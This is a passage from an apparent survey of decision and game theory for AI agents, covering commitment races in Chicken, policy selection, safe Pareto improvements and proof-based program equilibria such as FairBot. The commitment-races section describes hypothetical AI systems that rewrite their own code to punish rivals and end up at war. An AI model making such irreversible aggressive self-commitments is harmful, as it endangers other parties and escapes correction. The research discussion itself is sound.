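Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, both choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability s, the agent expects:

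swerving: 3 × (1 − s) + 1 × s = 3 − 2s

going straight: 4 × (1 − s) = 4 − 4s

The two are equal when s is 1/2. Each driver then goes straight half the time, a quarter of games end in a crash, and each driver's expected payoff is 2.

Exact copies that follow FDT do better. They share one output, so they compare the payoff of 3 if both swerve with 0 if both go straight, and they swerve. Between agents that aren't copies, FDT's advice depends on the graph. An agent that expects its opponent to foresee its choice and give the best reply draws an arrow from its own output to the opponent's and goes straight, so two FDT agents that both draw this arrow crash. An agent swerves if it thinks its opponent will go straight regardless of what the agent does.

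Suppose everyone knows that an agent stops thinking after a few steps and goes straight. An opponent that thinks for longer works this out and swerves. The opponent gets 1 despite reasoning correctly, while the agent gets 4. If the opponent also stops after a few steps and goes straight, neither has time to work out what the other will do, and both get 0.

Stopping early helps an agent only if its opponent learns that it does this. Against an opponent who never learns of the habit and goes straight half the time, the agent averages a payoff of 2, the same as in the random equilibrium.

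### Stopping early as a move in the game

Deciding when to stop thinking is a game in its own right. Let p be the probability that the opponent stops early and goes straight, and suppose that two agents who both keep thinking will find their way to swerving. The agent expects:

stopping early: 4 × (1 − p)

thinking longer: 1 × p + 3 × (1 − p)

The payoffs are the same as in Chicken, with "stop early" in place of "go straight". Stopping early is better if p is below 1/2. An agent that puts p at 40 per cent expects 2.4 from stopping early and 2.2 from thinking on. At 60 per cent, it expects 1.6 from stopping early and 1.8 from thinking on.

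However, two agents that keep thinking may fail to cooperate. If they choose at random instead and expect 2 each, stopping early is better whenever p is below 2/3. In the symmetric equilibrium of this larger game, each agent stops early two thirds of the time, about 47 per cent of games end in a crash, and each agent expects 1.33, a third less than if neither could stop early.

### Commitment races

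Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this pressure affects a wide range of agents. He calls them consequentialists, meaning that they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats, however malicious. Concern for reputation usually holds them back, since a child who hands over lunch money once will probably have to do so again. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, even though all of them would be better off if everyone thought for longer first.

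"First" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose one driver decides on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If the Monday driver worked out what the Tuesday driver would do and responded to it, the Monday driver moved second. A very fast thinker can therefore lose a commitment race by using its speed to study the opponent before deciding.

Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. They define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope for. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

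Two reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $10, and Ann has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is $5 for Ann and $10 for Bob, so it gives Ann $3.33 and Bob $6.67. If Ann has committed to the Nash solution and Bob to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their claims add up to $11.67.

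Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not foresee such disasters, because the pressure to commit early makes them decide before they are as wise as they will later be. He isn't reassured that serious threats and destructive fights are rare among people, because people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI could do it by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine that she could have made any such threat credible. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way of enforcing it. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but isn't certain.

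Adding an escape clause to a commitment doesn't obviously help. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and only afterwards check what the other has done. Each could have included a promise to drop its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible. But it might leave the promise out, reasoning that an opponent who knew of it would simply make a high demand.

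### Choosing a policy at an early stage

The driver who thinks longer does worse because of something it calculates, whereas Parfit's hitchhiker was tempted by something it observed. An agent can be updateless about calculations as well as observations. Suppose a reliable predictor looks up the trillionth digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it gives the agent $1,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid if told the digit was odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit assigns odd and even equal probability, so it values a policy of paying at $450. If the agent calculates the digit first and finds that it is odd, it sees only a request for $100.

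Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is to choose a policy at an early stage of reasoning, while the agent still doesn't know such facts. The agent's beliefs come from logical induction and improve the longer it runs. Let P<sub>k</sub> be its beliefs at stage k. An agent with time to reach stage n first runs to a much earlier stage, f(n), which might be the logarithm of n. It then does two things:

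1. Using P<sub>f(n)</sub>, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs, P<sub>n</sub>, and returns an action.
2. It runs on to stage n, feeds P<sub>n</sub> into that program and does what the program returns.

The agent still uses what it learns later, but its early beliefs determine how. It occasionally tries a policy at random so that it doesn't keep underrating a policy it has never used.

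This handles the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor computes less than the agent. Suppose the agent can reach stage 1,000,000, the predictor can reach stage 1,000, and the agent chooses its policy at stage 20, roughly the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000. At stage 20, the agent can't tell what the predictor will forecast, but it can expect the predictor to reproduce the first 20 stages and see which policy comes out. It therefore expects the box to be full if it adopts the policy "take one box, whatever I find out later", so it adopts that policy. The predictor foresees this and puts the million in the box. By stage 1,000,000, the agent knows that the box is full and still takes only that box.

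The best policy depends on how the predictor responds. If it fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take one box, the agent can take one box just over 95 per cent of the time and earn almost $50 more on average than if it always did. If the amount in the box is proportional to that probability, each percentage point of probability shifted to taking both boxes costs the agent $10,000 and gains it about $10, so it should always take one box.

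Suppose instead that the agent chooses its policy at stage 5,000. It has already worked out the forecast by then, so it picks a policy of taking both boxes, as Drescher's agent did. The predictor never reaches stage 5,000, but over many such problems it learns what agents like this do and leaves the box empty.

An agent that chooses at stage 3 has the opposite problem. Its beliefs are still close to arbitrary, so it might expect the predictor to reward people who take both boxes, or see no connection between the forecast and its policy. A reader asked Demski whether the agent could look for such problems and settle them at the start, and he replied that its initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Choosing earlier lets the agent stay updateless about facts that are easier to calculate, such as the tenth digit of π, but it has to take crazier possibilities seriously and takes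 longer to reach sensible policies. Demski offers no rule for choosing f.

Changing f doesn't help with every problem. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If it crosses only as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent had proved by stage f(n) that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would yield 0. So the agent can prove that if it has a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing yields 0, and concludes that it should never cross except as an experiment. Demski hadn't checked every detail of this argument, but he was fairly sure that any f that keeps growing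 eventually reaches the proof.

In Chicken, policy selection gives each agent a reason to pick an f that makes it choose its policy before the other does. If one agent chooses at stage 20 and the other at stage 1,000, only the second can reproduce the other's choice. The first adopts "always go straight" and gets 4, while the second learns this before choosing and gets 1. The second would do better to choose at stage 10, and the first might respond by choosing at stage 5. At such early stages, neither knows much about the game. Demski expects play between such agents to change dramatically when they use different f, though he discusses the prisoner's dilemma, not Chicken.

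Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, suggested adding another level, where even earlier beliefs determine how the agent uses its early beliefs. Demski preferred to use human intuitions to decide which facts the agent should be updateless about. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra levels give more protection against learning something harmful, but leave more of the decision to a very early and silly stage of the agent's thinking. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because the agent's beliefs are chaotic when it has learned too little, and it can be exploited when it has learned too much. It could know exactly where to stop only if it had already thought everything through or been lucky in its initial beliefs.

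### Whether an updateless agent has to race

Some commentators deny that an updateless agent needs to race. On their account, the agent uses extra time to look for policies that do better from its original standpoint, and acts on the best one it has found so far. They argue that knowing more never makes the agent worse off, because it can always do what its more ignorant self would have done. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that updateless agents should fear information.

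An agent like this needn't swerve when it discovers that its opponent has committed to going straight. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky considers someone who demands $6 out of $10 when Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other person gets slightly less than $5 on average. In Chicken, the agent can do the same by going straight slightly more than a quarter of the time. Its opponent then averages just under 3, the payoff each would have got if both had swerved.

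Resisting reduces the agent's average payoff against a committed bully from 1 to about 0.75. As with the demand for $9, resisting is still worthwhile if more than one bully in nine would back down on learning that the agent resists.

Refusing at random also does less damage than open conflict when two agents disagree about what is fair. If Ann proposes $5 each but Bob thinks she deserves only $3.33, he accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time. If Bob proposes $6.67 for himself, Ann accepts slightly less than three quarters of the time. They lose a quarter to a third of their deals, but neither has to punish the other for the proposal.

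Kokotajlo agreed with most of this, and said this was why he had written about consequentialists in his narrow sense, which excludes an agent that refuses $4 out of principle. He worried that people might build AI systems that are consequentialists in that sense, or that a system might pass through such a phase before becoming more sophisticated. Wei Dai was less hopeful, having thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He found it plausible that no neat solution exists, and that everyone will try to win the races as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't resolve the underlying problem either, and had only been describing properties a solution would need.

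Soto argued in 2024 that the outcome depends on the agent's prior, the beliefs it uses to judge policies. The agent has to decide in advance which later information will affect its actions, and how. Opponents can exploit the agent as before if that decision takes account of everything it will learn; otherwise, the agent is relying on its early beliefs. Two agents might each think, before looking any further, that the other has a 40 per cent chance of stopping early. By the sums above, both should stop thinking early and go straight, so they crash even though neither has made a mistake by its own standard.

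Soto responds similarly to Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair demands. The opponent may reason one level further up and punish agents whose idea of fairness differs from its own, expecting them to adapt. Under some priors, this looks as sensible as Yudkowsky's policy does under his. Greater intelligence may not solve this problem because it helps both sides, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier for a player to beat a copy of itself.

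A single updateless agent, judged by its own prior, needn't fear information. In Chicken, however, the crash happens because the two agents' priors are incompatible, and neither agent can fix this by getting better at maximising expected utility under its own prior. If both start out fairly sure that the other will resist bullying, Yudkowsky's policy works well, and each has little reason to stop thinking early.

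Another suggestion is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays the driver who rescues it from the desert. It loses bets on digits of π, but supporters of the rule expect such bets to be rare. In Chicken, it swerves for a payoff of 1 when it has worked out that the opponent will go straight. Soto doubts that observations and calculations can always be told apart, and expects some opponents to exploit agents that follow the rule.

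### A stopping point that doesn't depend on the next thought

In 2026, one contributor to these discussions concluded that an agent trying to avoid losing a commitment race would have to stop thinking at exactly the right moment, without choosing that moment based on what it would have thought next. Once the agent has worked out a damaging fact, it can't simply ignore it. Erasing the memory doesn't help unless the agent returns to a state from which it would learn the same fact again in the same way, which defeats the purpose.

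A driver can't follow the rule "stop thinking just before discovering that the opponent will go straight", because knowing that this discovery is coming means having already made it. A rule such as "stop after 20 steps" or "decide before simulating anyone" avoids this problem. But the driver, or anyone who designs it, has to choose the number 20 without investigating the opponents the driver will meet. The contributor considered a general solution implausible.

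The same person pointed out that losing a race sometimes does little harm. If the winner has turned itself into a rock in the middle of the road, a physically powerful loser can blow up the rock with dynamite and drive straight on. If using the dynamite reduces the loser's payoff by less than 3, this is better than swerving, which gives a payoff of only 1. An agent can't win every race and also get anything useful done, so it may be wiser to accept some losses. The winner also risks that its opponent hasn't noticed that it has lost, or resents the whole idea, and goes straight anyway.

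The payoffs affect how tempting it is to stop early. Suppose a driver who swerved alone got 2.9 instead of 1, only 0.1 less than if both drivers swerved. An agent that expected two patient thinkers to swerve should then stop early only if its opponent had less than about a 26 per cent chance of stopping early, rather than 50 per cent.

### Committing before looking

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that agents can think about game theory for as long as they like, provided they commit before simulating each other. The only other deadline comes when an agent has done so much computation that nobody else can simulate it and read its commitment. In thought experiments, extremely simple agents, like rocks with ultimatums attached, seem to win commitment races. The post argued that real rocks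 have no power, and that if a clever agent builds a rock, others should negotiate with the builder.

Agents that commit without looking may still ask for too much, so the post proposed a graded punishment. Two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits in advance to claiming 51 per cent. They take half each. Each then destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, and a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each act of destruction increases the other's shortfall and so leads to more. If x is the share that each ends up with, then:

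x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

The solution is 47 per cent each, so the two agents lose 6 per cent of the pie between them. Without the further punishment, an agent could claim 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30, and still keep 49 per cent if it was wrong.

This works well only for small overlaps. If the agents follow the same rule but both claim 60 per cent, each ends up with 20 per cent. If both claim 66⅔ per cent, they destroy the whole pie. The post assumed that highly intelligent agents would guess each other's claims closely, but two agents with different ideas of fairness might not.

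Within a day of publishing the argument, the author lost confidence in it and put the chance that it worked at 75 per cent. The author was unsure whether an agent could think carefully about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other party in enough detail to be influenced by it. Three days later the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that became a rock before it knew of the exception. This would help the agent when it met such rocks, and wouldn't give anyone who knew of the exception a reason to become one. But agents would then benefit from turning themselves into rocks before they learned of the exception, so the race to commit early would start again. The author still thought that graded punishment might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the one in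 the title.

### Making the crash less costly

Research on safe Pareto improvements leaves aside the question of who should swerve. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have bargained without it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two parties make the same demands they would have made anyway, but agree that if the demands are incompatible, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

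In Chicken, the drivers might agree that whenever both choose to go straight, they will hold a lottery in which both swerve one time in three and crash otherwise. The lottery is worth 1 to each, which is what a driver gets by swerving while the other goes straight. If they keep choosing at random as before, each expects 2.25 instead of 2.

However, the agreement also makes going straight less risky. A driver whose opponent goes straight now gets 1 whether it swerves or not, and a driver whose opponent swerves still gains by going straight, so neither has any reason to swerve. If both always go straight, each gets 1, half of what it expected without the agreement.

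DiGiovanni therefore discusses conditions on how the parties choose their demands. The simpler one, participation independence, requires an agent to demand the same as it would have if its counterpart hadn't joined the agreement. In earlier work, he and his colleagues gave assumptions under which each agent would choose to take part and end up no worse off than if it had fully conceded. Each agent has to be able to check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, which people can rarely do but programs that read each other's code sometimes can. The proofs also assume that agents commit independently of one another, so they don't yet cover an agent that announces its commitment first to influence the others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption.

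A second approach changes the whole payoff table, so that the players have no new reason to be aggressive. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede outright. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so the second would normally never do it. Each player may expect to win and get 5, or claim to, so as to bargain better. No outcome is worth more than 8 in total, so they can't agree on one that gives both what they expect.

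Instead, they write down "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They have promised beforehand what they will do in the real game after each result:

| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
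| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves every comparison between options, so a player who would have dared in the original game has the same reasons to write "dare". If the players treat the two games alike, each player's payoff rises or stays the same in every outcome, and neither has to predict what the other would have done.

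Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that observers can check afterwards whether players kept promises of this kind, so courts or concern for reputation might lead players to keep them. Because nobody has to inspect a player's reasoning, the method is easier to use than DiGiovanni's when the players are people or governments.

It doesn't work for the version of Chicken at the start of this section, even if the drivers can pay each other. Both swerving already gives the highest total, so a payoff of 3 has to stay at 3. The only "multiply and add" rule that keeps 3 at 3 without lowering 4 or 0 is the one that changes nothing. The 2026 paper shows that the players could overcome this by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write down. That works in almost any game whose total payoff varies between outcomes.

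Safe Pareto improvements help an agent with limited computation, because it can agree to one without knowing who would have won. But the agents may insist on different improvements, which recreates the original dispute. They also have to allow for an agreement before they fix their choices. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such agreements by default, but that hasty commitments could rule them out. An agent that stops after a few steps and commits to going straight no matter what can't take part in the lottery, even if it later discovers that its opponent has done the same.

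## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other

In Chicken, committing to go straight deters an opponent only if the opponent learns of the commitment in time. If the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, each can see the other's commitment before either acts. Researchers have built such programs that need only limited computation and still cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as FDT recommends for twins.

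Each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. His example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects against that player, who then gets at most 1. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) traces the same program to papers by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s.

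This cooperation is as brittle as cooperation between FDT agents who count only exact matches. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, February 2026), Oesterheld points out that it would break if one program had an extra space, or if one were written as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if the programs are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect".

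Comparing code can also support very unequal bargains. In another of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.4. Each player can submit a program that follows this arrangement if the other program is exactly the expected one, and defects otherwise. The first player would get only 1 by submitting something else, so this is an equilibrium too. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't settle how the players should share the gains.

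### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted a program that could work out whom to cooperate with. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

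Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is harder to predict because each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it looks as though neither can go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what the programs would do. About 95 per cent predicted that the search for a proof would fail and both would defect.

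The proof uses Löb's theorem, the result behind Troll Bridge. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove the "if" statement from the two programs' code, because a proof that both cooperate would give each program the proof it searches for, and both would then cooperate.

1. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then both FairBots cooperate." Quining allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
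2. Suppose L is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L is provable. Putting this together with L, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
3. If the system can prove that both cooperate, they do, because of how their code works. So if L is provable, both FairBots cooperate.
4. That is exactly what L says, so steps 2 and 3 have proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3 both FairBots cooperate.

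Written out in full, these steps are a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds such a proof and therefore cooperates. Each program only has to find a finite proof and never runs the other, so there is no infinite regress.

The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players. If two programs each defected when they found a proof that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, the same steps would prove that both defect. This doesn't happen with FairBots because finding a proof of defection doesn't trigger any action in their code.

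Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems. The argument is even simpler for CIMCIC, a close relative of FairBot that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. When CIMCIC plays a copy of itself, the two halves of that statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial. CIMCIC can't be misled, as Drescher's agent was, by an "if" statement that is true only because its first half is false. Once it finds the proof, it cooperates, which makes the first half true.

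### How long the proof may be

FairBot as described can't run on a computer, because its search has no limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits the search to proofs of up to k characters. His FairBot defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates.

Löb's original theorem doesn't cover this program because some steps in the argument make the proof longer, and the length limit has to leave room for that. In step 2, for example, the system has to prove that L has a proof, which takes more characters than the proof of L itself.

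Let p(k) be a claim about programs with limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Write □<sub>n</sub> p for "p has a proof of at most n characters". Critch's theorem says that if the system proves

for every k, if □<sub>f(k)</sub> p(k), then p(k)

and f(k) grows fast enough, then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k. For two FairBots, f(k) is simply k.

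How fast f(k) must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it is described within the proof system. Critch expects the length to increase only in proportion in well-designed systems. In that case, f(k) must grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write k. Raising the limit from a million to a billion characters adds only about ten binary digits each time k appears in the proof, but leaves room for a proof a thousand times longer. There is therefore always a limit large enough for the proof to fit.

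The two programs don't need the same limit on proof length. Critch proves that two different programs of this kind cooperate if both limits are above some threshold and each program searches through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold. Keeping track of the necessary proof lengths is an open problem listed by Critch and colleagues.

The search can also be short even when the limit is long. The theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs try strings. Alphabetical order would take far too long, but if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Programs written separately need slightly different proofs, so a practical FairBot would need good heuristics for finding them.

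### When the limit is too short

Suppose two FairBots need a proof of 5,000 characters to establish that they cooperate. Ann's can search proofs of up to a billion characters, and Bob's can search proofs of up to 1,000. Bob's program finds no proof, so it defects. Ann's higher limit doesn't help, because there is no proof that Bob's program cooperates when it actually defects. Her program therefore defects too, and each player gets 1 instead of 3.

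If Ann knows Bob's limit before she submits her program, she can do better, for example by adding the first line "if the opponent's code is exactly Bob's, cooperate" and leaving the rest as it was. A proof that her program cooperates with Bob's then has to cover only that line. If the proof fits into 1,000 characters, both programs cooperate and both players get 3. Bob also gains from her knowing the limit. She can't use it to exploit him, because his program cooperates only when it has a valid proof that hers will.

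Bob's short limit can hurt an opponent who doesn't know about it. If a program always cooperates but its code is so complicated that Bob's FairBot can't verify this in 1,000 characters, FairBot defects, and Bob gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who expects to meet FairBots therefore has a reason to write code that is easy to understand.

The outcome when time runs out depends on the program's default action. Critch and colleagues also study a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will. The table compares the two programs.

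| Pairing | Limit too short to find a proof | Limit long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | 1 each | 3 each |
| FairBot and a program that always cooperates | FairBot 4, cooperator 0 | 3 each |
| Two CUPODs | 3 each | 1 each |
| CUPOD and a program that always defects | CUPOD 0, defector 4 | 1 each |

An opponent who knows CUPOD's limit can exploit it. If the limit is 10 characters, CUPOD can't even prove that a program consisting of "defect" will defect. A limit of a billion is enough for that proof, but an opponent who knows the limit could try to write a defecting program whose behaviour takes even longer to verify.

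CUPOD seems more cooperative than FairBot, but two CUPODs cooperate only while neither has enough computation to analyse the other. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions might behave similarly. Two organisations that cooperate because neither understands the other well could stop cooperating once each can see how the other works. The analogy is loose, since organisations don't search for formal proofs, but it is a reason to decide what an institution does by default before making its workings public.

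### Simulating the opponent

Proving things about a large, messy program may be impractical, so a program could instead simulate its opponent and copy whatever the simulation does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Oesterheld's solution in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) is a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulates, so the first program cooperates too. With ε at 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average, including the first program.

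This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the "previous round" is simulated, so the players need to meet only once.

A larger ε saves computation but raises the average payoff to defectors. A program that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. With ε at 0.05, it gets 1.15. With ε at 0.5, the average chain has only two levels, but the defector gets 2.5. Cooperating earns 3, so an opponent who knows ε gains by defecting only if ε is above 2/3.

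The length of the chain varies a lot, which is a problem for an opponent with a strict time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if the simulation hasn't finished. Suppose BudgetBot plays Oesterheld's program with ε at 0.05, and the simulation can run that program 60 times in one second. The simulation then takes too long with probability 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and BudgetBot defects against a program that cooperates with opponents that cooperate. If the simulation has time for only 20 runs, the probability is about 36 per cent. A program written with BudgetBot's time limit in mind can avoid this by giving its answer sooner, but it gains nothing by defecting, because BudgetBot would copy that too.

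Filan objects that two such programs waste a lot of effort repeatedly simulating each other, whereas the proof that two FairBots cooperate only has to be found once. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a program could analyse the chain of simulations before running it. When both programs are of his kind, the chain always ends in cooperation, so there is no need to run it.

The problem is worse in games with more than two players. With three players and ε at 0.05, each program would start 1.9 new simulations on average, so simulations multiply faster than they stop. In the interview, Oesterheld describes a later method in which a program passes the same list of random numbers to every simulation it starts, so they all stop at the same level. The number of simulations can still double at each level unless the program reuses the results of identical ones.

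Programs that simulate and programs that search for proofs can cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves this for FairBot, CIMCIC and Oesterheld's own program. CIMCIC can easily prove that if it cooperates, Oesterheld's program will too, because that program either cooperates outright or does whatever CIMCIC does. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does not cooperate with the others. The result partially answers the worry that agents who approximate FDT differently will defect against each other, since each of the three programs treats the others much as it would treat a copy, despite their different code and methods.

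### What the programs have in common with FDT

Most of the researchers who developed these programs don't advocate FDT, but their work is related to it. Yudkowsky co-wrote the FairBot paper, which credits alternatives to CDT and EDT as its inspiration. LaVictoire's *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the result to a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and to earlier discussions of decision theory on LessWrong.

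FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, as an FDT agent does with its twin, but it doesn't follow FDT's procedure. It never compares the value of cooperating with the value of defecting, or calculates what would follow if its output were different, so it needs no theory of logical counterfactuals. Its programmer has already decided that it should cooperate whenever it can prove that the opponent will.

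A CDT agent that has to submit a program and expects to meet a FairBot would submit one that provably cooperates. It can see that the FairBot will read the program, so submitting a provably cooperative one will cause the FairBot to cooperate. The success of these programs is therefore no argument for FDT over CDT as a way of choosing which program to submit.

Critch nevertheless sees a difficulty for CDT. Imagine two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, about to print their answers at the same moment. If we reason as a CDT agent does about its twin, either FairBot would do better to print "defect". But no program can defect against a FairBot and receive cooperation in return. Defenders of CDT can reply, as they do about Parfit's hitchhiker, that a program may be better off being the kind that cooperates even though cooperating is the worse act. The example doesn't settle that disagreement,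 but it shows that a program with a finite computational budget can have the useful disposition.

FairBot also departs from FDT by cooperating with a program that always cooperates, which earns it a payoff of 3. FDT recommends defecting for a payoff of 4, because that program's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's. LaVictoire and colleagues think FairBot's cooperation here is a flaw, and compare it to going out with a cold and infecting one's friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse.

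Their remedy, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't rule out that a FairBot might "prove" that a defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBots, and defects against unconditional cooperators. LaVictoire and colleagues expected versions with limited proofs to work as well, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues still listed whether such a version exists as an open question.

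PrudentBot's test can also exclude a program that would cooperate with it. If ε is 0.05, Oesterheld's program cooperates with a defector 5 per cent of the time, so PrudentBot will cooperate with that program only if PrudentBot's author has set the required rate of defection against defectors at 95 per cent or lower.

Oesterheld is less sure that it is right to defect against programs that always cooperate. Whoever wrote such a program might have chosen it at random from a series in which the second program cooperates only with those that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program facing the unconditional cooperator may therefore be in a simulation run by the second program, which will defect in return if it defects. He thinks this matters when a strategic opponent wrote the code, but not when the opponent is the equivalent of a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

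### Tournaments of submitted programs

People have submitted programs for such games in several tournaments, and the results have borne little resemblance to the theory. In one tournament on LessWrong, entrants wrote their programs in the programming language Scheme. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave the example of a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent would cooperate with one particular program that always cooperates.

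This test is easy to defeat. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that an opponent can detect when it is playing a naive program, cooperate in that case, and defect in the real game.

Twenty-one programs entered the tournament. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate. They may have done well because simulating a random program once reveals little about what it will do next. Such a program could cooperate when an opponent simulated it, then defect in the actual game. No program played against a copy of itself, so the tournament did not test the pairing where theory predicts cooperation most confidently.

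In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld recalls that many programs in an early tournament only checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He doesn't think we can learn much about the strategic problem from such contests. He guesses that perhaps 30 per cent of entries in a typical tournament do nothing useful, so anyone who wants to win should look for ways to exploit them.

Filan entered a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, and any program that ran for too long was disqualified. Some people wrote clever programs within these limits, but Filan found that for others, searching the opponent's code for telltale strings was better than nothing. Each person could submit up to three programs, and people could bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit two programs that cooperated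 only with the third, and bet on the third.

Budgets thus mattered in practice, though not in the way Critch's theorem describes. The entrants had limited time and skill, and their programs had limited running time. A FairBot gains nothing from looking for proofs of cooperation if nobody else submits a program whose cooperation it can prove.

### Language models as programmers

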